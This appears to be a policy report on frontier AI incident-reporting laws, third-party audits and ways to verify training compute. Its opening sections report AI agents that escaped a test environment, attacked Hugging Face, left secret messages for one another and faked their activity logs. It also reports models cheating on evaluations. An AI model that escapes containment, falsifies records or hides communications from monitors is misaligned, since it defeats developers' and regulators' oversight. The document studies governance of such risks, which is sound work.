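Three of the four categories don't fit the incident. Public accounts mention no stolen weights and no injuries. The definition of catastrophic risk does include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

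The deception category is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three questions and find the answer to each uncertain. One is whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. It found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. Falsifying records that the developer relies on looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring.

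Arnold and Llerena read the law's exception for evaluations more narrowly than KQED, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI.

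The last condition for a reporting duty, which they consider the hardest to meet, is that the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The damage was limited, and almost any gain in ability adds some risk. But about 700 agents joined an unsupervised attack on a real company, which is evidence of what they might do with a more valuable target. The law doesn't define "materially", so OpenAI had a defensible reason not to report.

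California's Office of Emergency Services reached the same conclusion as IFP. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on August 10, before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, that the incident "did not meet the threshold". IFP is therefore right about how California has applied its law, but the law's wording leaves more room for a reporting duty than IFP's unqualified claim suggests.

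Even a reporting duty would not have made the details public. Both laws send reports to a state office, exempt them from public-records requests and require the office to publish only anonymized, combined information once a year. California requires reports to include little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had and how long OpenAI took to notice.

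The two federal bills would probably have covered the incident. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", but agents leaving a test environment and attacking another company would fit any ordinary meaning of the term. Moran's bill would have covered the incident if Commerce had designated the models, because the agents sought unauthorized access to outside systems. Its exception for evaluations applies only if the evaluation was designed to produce the behavior and was the sole cause of it, the model was not in production, and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act similarly in deployment.

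The bill's near-miss clause might also have applied. It covers serious harm that was reasonably likely but was avoided because of a third party's conduct or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Hugging Face's own defenses may have prevented something worse.

The position in the EU is less clear. OpenAI has signed the Code, and a cyberattack by one of its models could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act excludes models still in research, so it may not have covered the more powerful of the two models.

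If OpenAI had connected its models to the attack on July 17, its report would have been due on July 20 under the FRONTIER Act, July 24 under Moran's bill and August 1 under SB 53, had SB 53 applied. OpenAI went public on July 21, so only the FRONTIER Act's deadline would have fallen earlier. But Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May, and the METR and Redwood investigators agreed not to examine how it responded. If OpenAI had grounds for a reasonable belief then, the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would have run out long before July.

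A company can only report incidents it notices. In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Fortune (2026).

### How developers define the threshold themselves

California's law leaves developers to define, in their frontier AI frameworks, which abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The largest companies have included the ability to do AI research.

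The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be progress fast enough, for several months, to produce a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

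Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI development and for automating it. A model crosses the acceleration threshold if its use makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically. It crosses the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set its lower threshold at full automation of the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of progress, defined roughly as two average years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version emphasizes dramatic acceleration.

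A company can cross its own threshold without having to file an incident report in California or New York. The state might learn of the crossing from the company's next quarterly risk summary, or the public might learn of it from the report published with a new model. Lawmakers could require companies to report the crossing itself, but companies would then have a reason to set their thresholds high. Companies can also change their thresholds. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but does not require approval. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED.

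### Why "materially accelerate" is hard to apply

A seven-day deadline suits an event with a date, such as a break-in, but an acceleration in research usually has no such date. IFP cites data showing that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubles roughly every seven months, which is growth of about 10 percent a month and 2 percent in seven days. Task length is not research speed, but if research speed also rose gradually, no single week would stand out as the one when the acceleration became material.

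How large an acceleration in research appears depends heavily on the baseline. If each new model makes a company's research 10 percent faster than it was with the previous model, research will be more than twice as fast after eight models (1.1^8 is about 2.14). The company could honestly report a small change each time if it compared each model only with its predecessor, but it would see research speed double if it measured from a fixed starting year. All three companies' frameworks use past progress as a baseline for acceleration, but Moran's bill doesn't set one.

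Waiting for firm evidence delays the report. OpenAI's framework requires a speed-up to last several months, so it can't trigger a report in the first week. The bill's "reasonably believes" standard should start the clock sooner, but a company could reasonably remain unsure for months, especially when measures of automation conflict. A test of whether a model can do a particular research job is easier to date, because the model either passes or fails, but it is a weaker guide to how fast the company's research is going.

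Commerce could settle much of this in the guidelines that the bill requires within 180 days. It could choose a baseline year, set a reporting threshold such as twice that year's pace, and ask for another report at each further doubling. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies would all apply the same one. IFP wants CAISI to develop thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research, and says that the government and the leading companies have not agreed on any.

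### How broad should the trigger be?

The main argument for a broad trigger is that it gives early warning. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If a government hears about this only after someone has been hurt, it will have little time to prepare, and it would probably have learned of such a disaster without a reporting law.

Arnold and Llerena also object that current laws make companies answer difficult questions, such as whether a model was deceptive, before they have to report. Reports are supposed to provide the evidence for answering those questions. Arnold and Llerena would require reports on unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

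Voluntary disclosure has revealed some incidents but is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents too. Other developers may have had no incidents, or may not have disclosed them.

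Supporters of a narrow trigger worry that a broader one would give a regulator more reports than it could use. The California emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Moran's bill could create this problem because its clause on escaping human control covers any attempt to deceive an evaluator, however trivial. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Under the bill, the developer of a covered model that did this might have to tell the Commerce Department within a week.

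Suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a month on covered models, and one task in 10,000 includes an attempt to deceive an evaluator or get around a safeguard. Commerce would receive 500 reports a month. If 2 percent of them mattered, its staff would have to find ten serious cases among 490 false alarms. Companies might also test their models less thoroughly if they had to file a report on every surprising result.

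Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by varying the form of the report. A company in an emergency could send a short notice and explain later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymize some of them. The agency could drop categories that were no longer informative.

Over-reporting is mostly a risk with rules about behavior, because a model can misbehave thousands of times a day. A laboratory builds only a few leading models a year, and each would cross a given threshold for AI research ability once. A broad trigger for self-improvement would therefore produce few reports, even if some were false alarms. Moran's bill would be better if it dropped "unprompted" from its clause on AI research and added a test of seriousness to its clause on escaping human control.

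## Who audits the developers, and what may the auditors see?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to have an outsider check its reports, although California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Illinois will be the first state to require outside checks, with annual audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal audit and add a deeper examination for the largest companies. The EU's regulator can demand documents and test models itself.

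### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois requires a company to hire an auditor every year if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have no comparable requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

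Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company complies with an entire section of the law. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have, because incident reporting comes under a different section.

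The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety.

Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the law. But the company can make them read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Such precautions make sense for the details of a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a criticism that the company disputes.

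The audit report must say whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. However, the law gives officials no routine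 right to it.

### Two kinds of examiner in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an audit much like the Illinois one. In the U.S. House text, the rules on payment, financial interests, competence and the contents of the report are nearly word for word the same as those in Illinois. The auditor would check only whether the company follows its own framework, a narrower task than in Illinois, but would have wider access, explicitly covering records, staff and systems as well as materials. The company would also have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions, including the audit report.

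Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The assessment would cover internal use as well as public releases.

Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One way to apply this test is to multiply the damage a catastrophe would cause by its probability. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. An IVO would have little evidence for choosing between those probabilities because nothing like the event has happened, so two competent IVOs could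 reach opposite conclusions from the same files.

At least every six months, an IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the report before the government saw it. If the report arrived on June 1, the developer would have until June 15 to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan, and by July 1 the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings.

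If an IVO decided between regular reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplement. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether someone else could reproduce the findings.

Developers would have to give an IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. They could impose only narrowly tailored confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought the public version of the report left out too much, the Under Secretary could review the redactions. Illinois has no equivalent procedure.

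To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Detailed rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding would follow within 180 days of enactment. An IVO would lose its license if:

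- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work
- it lost its independence from the AI industry
- a model it had verified failed the benefit-and-risk test
- its methods became obsolete
- it broke its other obligations under the bill

An IVO whose verified model failed the test could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. It would have a strong reason to report problems, because wrongly clearing a model could end its business.

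The bill is much more lenient about lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO might lose its license but would pay no damages. The immunity doesn't extend to the developer.

In June, the same two lead sponsors released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, with a simpler audit system. According to DLA Piper, IVOs licensed by CAISI would have checked both compliance and adequacy for all large developers twice a year. Under the July bill, a company in the large tier but below the very large one would have only an annual compliance audit by an unlicensed firm. The bill also moves licensing from CAISI to the new Under Secretary. The June provisions would have expired after three years, while the summary of the July bill from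 Rep. Trahan's office mentions no expiry date.

### The regulator as examiner

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. That documentation covers training compute, so the AI Office can ask for the figures behind a FLOP count. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of each request, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act doesn't require a yearly audit of these developers.

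Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents weren't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. That access can be through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including access to source code.

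| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner judges | Compliance with the law's section on frameworks, public reports and risk summaries | Compliance with the company's own framework | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Compliance with the Act; systemic risk |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months | Whenever the regulator decides |
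| Who chooses the examiner | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed organizations | Regulator |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted | Documents, other necessary information, the model and source code |
| Can officials see the unredacted findings? | No routine right | Yes, the Under Secretary | Yes, the Under Secretary and Attorney General | Yes |

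The EU's arrangement keeps companies from choosing their own examiners, but it doesn't guarantee an examination in any particular year. It also depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff or finding outside experts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that most governments can hire and keep such people. They would have private auditors do the work while public bodies set the rules and punish negligence, which would also keep governments from holding all the power over AI oversight. The hiring problem is real, though several of the authors work for organizations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits.

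The EU's Code of Practice already includes some private assessment. Companies that sign it must undergo independent external evaluations to the extent that they can find qualified assessors.

### What a compliance audit would establish

An audit can confirm that a company follows its safety framework without establishing whether the framework is adequate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this kind of audit, a compliance review, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are enough to control the risk. When the paper appeared in May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

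Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. The company gives its auditor a list of 12 models, and the auditor finds from the test records that staff used one of them for nine days before its test. The public would otherwise not have heard about this deviation. But the audit won't necessarily show whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. It also won't reveal a thirteenth model that the company left off the list, unless the auditor compares the list with another record, such as one of how the company allocated its chips.

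The same limits apply to training compute, which neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act requires auditors to recalculate. An auditor might check the figure for a borderline model, because the company's framework has to cover all of its frontier models. But a company whose largest model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and which wrongly counted 9 × 10^25, would believe or claim that it was below the law's threshold and hire no auditor, so no audit would catch the error.

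The audits would also mostly not cover figures on AI research automation, since neither text requires companies to report them. The Illinois audit might cover one indirectly. If a company told the state that its internal use of AI was low-risk because people still did most of the research, and that was false, the statement could break the ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk, so the auditor would have to check it. The FRONTIER Act provides a weaker basis for checking such a figure, because its compliance audit would cover it only if the company had promised in its framework to track it.

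### How much confidence an audit can give

An audit's chance of catching a false figure depends largely on its depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favorable or not. Audits at the lower levels can catch mistakes but probably not fraud.

| Level | Length and typical access | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Rough cost |
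|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access, some internal information, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, records of compute use and decisions, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
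| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed runs if compute accounting is adequate | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

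The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the higher ones are small for these companies. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI over 36 months averages about $333 million a year, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would add 0.3 percent to a year's spending. Most companies probably worry more about giving outsiders access to trade secrets than about the fee.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They thought AAL-2 might be ready by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers.

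Neither American text specifies a level. The Illinois audit could be AAL-1 or AAL-2, depending on how much the auditor asks for and what counts as "reasonably necessary". The IVO assessment would be continuous, which is typical of AAL-3. But AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and under the bill the developer would hire the IVO. Under these definitions, neither audit would reach a level that reliably detects a hidden training run.

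An audit can also be correct about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test the public version of a model thoroughly while staff use a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions. Or the company might give the model a new tool a week after the audit, making the findings outdated. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. A yearly report can't do that, though the IVO's supplements come close.

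### What outside reviewers have seen so far

Developers have voluntarily let outsiders examine non-public evidence, and the best-documented cases involve Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from drafts, including an unredacted version, of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

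In March 2026, METR reviewed a later sabotage report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). It was confident partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence wouldn't exist for a model that a company used only internally.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 percent, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, METR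 couldn't have told whether they thought the chance was 1 percent or 49 percent.

Five employees had first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the people who had given the reassuring answer, and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) listed this miscounted answer as a significant issue and judged the report's evidence inadequate for its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

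A compliance audit could easily have missed this, because a company that promises to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and runs a survey to find out, has done what it promised. METR found the problem because it had the survey questions and could ask what happened in the follow-up conversations, although it saw only summaries of them.

Anthropic could veto publication of that review, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, but the company made no redactions. The same terms applied to an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would let a developer block publication of an audit report, though the developer could redact it.

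Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and other companies had pledged in a White House accord to use independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge is voluntary.

The deeper access produced more precise findings. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was consistent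 with the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up of only 1.3 times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's overall finding as development twice as fast as the year before.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

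Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. If an auditor's report under the Illinois law had similar redactions, state officials would normally receive the same redacted version as the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read the whole report.

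Few other companies have gone this far in public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so all four were willing to take part at least once. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

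### Who pays the auditor?

Both American texts let the audited company choose its auditor, an arrangement with a poor record in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Even an honest auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of getting next year's contract. Nonprofit reviewers face a similar pressure even if they take no fee, because they depend on the company's goodwill for access to its next model.

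The rule that payment can't depend on the result addresses only the most obvious form of this problem. Financial regulators and professional bodies often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 percent, and there may not be that many. A large professional-services firm would easily meet the limit, but such firms also sell consulting, and Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between consulting and audit work.

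The paper lists other possible sources of payment, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence yet on how well any of these would work, and the paper recommends urgent research instead of picking one. A levy seems the easiest to add to the FRONTIER Act, which already charges large developers a registration fee.

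Evidence from financial auditing does support some of the safeguards in the American texts. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, as both texts require. Personal conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Illinois bans financial interests between the company and the auditing firm, but only requires the report to disclose those of individual staff. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar compromise, which would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let others take part if they disclose them.

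### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body and doesn't sell audits.

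The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage. Its IVO duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organization with room for a client, so if no organization qualified, the duty would never start. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. Illinois requires companies to find an auditor in 2028 whether or not there are enough good ones. A fixed date gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people now, but if too few are ready, companies may end up with auditors who can check paperwork but know little about AI.

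An accounting firm could run the audit and subcontract parts of it to specialists in biology or model testing, as the FRONTIER Act would allow IVOs to do. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has none detailed enough for them to follow. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It covers matters such as an evaluator's independence, access and freedom to publish, but doesn't define how much evidence of safety is enough.

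American financial auditors answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The board sets standards, inspects audits and can punish bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's credentials. The Under Secretary would do part of that job for IVOs, but nobody would license the firms that carry out compliance audits in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act.

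Delaying audits until standards are complete would probably be a mistake. AI changes faster than standards bodies usually work, and companies may learn to satisfy a detailed checklist without becoming safer. METR's reviews show that skilled people can find real weaknesses without such a checklist. The reviewers needed access to the evidence behind a company's claims and freedom to decide which questions mattered.

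Compliance auditors have less freedom, because they measure a company against commitments it mostly wrote itself. A company that promises to "consider" outside advice before using a new model can pass more easily than one that promises to wait for an outside test. Illinois prescribes the topics a framework must cover but lets the company choose most of the commitments, so an annual audit could push cautious lawyers to write vaguer ones. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that temptation by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework and review them each year.

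## How could a regulator check a reported training run?

A regulator can already use documents and arithmetic to catch a company that understates its training compute tenfold, but no method now in use would reliably catch an understatement of 20 percent. Researchers have built better tools, including sensors for a chip's power cables and ways to re-run short stretches of training, but have mostly tested them on single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data centers. Governments still depend on the companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK had an independent technical way to check them.

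The company in the earlier examples ran 50,000 chips for 60 days at 40 percent of their peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which comes to about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose it documented only 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, to avoid the duties for systemic-risk models. The AI Office could start with the company's paperwork and, if that wasn't enough, look for evidence at its electricity supplier, its cloud company and finally its data center. An American regulator would usually have no figure to check, because the state laws don't require one.

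### Comparing the company's own estimates

The least intrusive check is to ask for both the hardware-based and the parameter-based estimates of training compute and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a gap of that size proves nothing. In the example, the chip records give a total 11.5 times the documented figure, so the company would have to explain the difference.

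Erben and colleagues set no rule for gaps between two and ten. In those cases, the regulator should ask for the numbers behind each estimate and compare them with those of other developers. If a company reports 10 percent utilization on chips that its competitors run at 40 percent, it is either using them unusually inefficiently or counting something differently.

The AI Office can already do all this under Article 91 of the AI Act. But because the company supplies every input, agreement between the estimates shows that the report is consistent and doesn't rule out fraud. The check is also too coarse for borderline cases. The example run exceeds California's threshold by only 4 percent, far less than the usual gap between two honest estimates. This imprecision is less serious because a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP is about as capable as one trained with slightly more.

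### Energy use

Chips draw power whenever they compute, and a utility normally meters the supply. A regulator can convert megawatt-hours into FLOP if it knows roughly how much power each chip uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume 850 watts at peak for a chip's workload plus 250 watts of constant overhead, or 1.1 kilowatts in all. If the run used 79,200 megawatt-hours, the calculation is:

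- 79,200,000 kilowatt-hours ÷ 1.1 kilowatts = 72 million chip-hours
- 72 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds = 2.59 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.59 × 10^11 chip-seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The 0.4 is utilization, which the meter doesn't show. It could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, so the true total could be between 5.2 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is still narrow enough to expose the false figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean the chips had spent two months at 3.5 percent of their peak speed. But the regulator could not object to a report of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would imply a believable 35 percent.

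The energy figure in a developer's technical documentation adds no independent evidence if the developer calculated it from its chip-hours. Electricity bills would be better evidence, but they cover a whole site, so the regulator would have to separate the run's electricity use from everything else there.

Energy use is also a less precise measure of computation than the calculation suggests. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on NVIDIA's A100 chip and found that it varied by a factor of about 25. Most of the variation came from the number format, and some from the values the chip was multiplying. Even among operations on 16-bit numbers, the energy varied by a factor of two.

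They then calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter could miss, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the same period. In a direct test, they added hidden work equal to 0.41 of that capacity without using more energy than an honest run might. They calculated an upper limit of 1.16, which is above 1 because chips work faster in some number formats than in others. The limit would fall to 0.34 if inspectors re-ran the declared work, measured its energy use and knew the original chips' clock speed, but there is no deployable way yet for them to find out that speed. The lowest limit, 0.059, depends on further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip.

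These shares come from one type of chip and may not hold for a whole data center. If they held in the example, 0.41 of capacity would be about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the entire run. Even 0.059 of capacity would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Energy records can reveal a large understatement, but they can't prove that the chips did nothing else.

### Working backward from test scores

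A regulator can also estimate training compute from how well the finished model performs. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to earlier models, that describe how a model's test loss falls as its size, training data and compute grow. Test loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and it can be used to predict the model's scores on standard tests. Erben and colleagues suggest working backward from a model's scores to its compute, for instance in spot checks of models that developers say are well below the threshold.

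The method works in theory, but a small error in the loss produces a large error in the compute estimate. If test loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent. Misjudging the loss by 1 percent would then change the compute estimate by about 22 percent. Scaling laws also go out of date. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, a formula fitted to models from two years ago would overstate a new model's compute about sixfold. Erben and colleagues give no error figure for the method, but Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

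In the example, a model documented at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like models trained with more than ten times as much compute. The AI Office would have good reason to ask questions, but not proof, since excellent data or distillation from a larger model could produce the same scores. The check's main advantage is that anyone can test a public model without the developer's help, but it doesn't work for models that a company keeps for internal use.

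### Records from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which keep detailed records to bill customers and maintain their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what data cloud companies hold, based on their privacy policies and interviews with six of the companies.

| Type of data | Examples | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
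|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster activity | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably with slower performance |
| Machine activity | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably with slower performance |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

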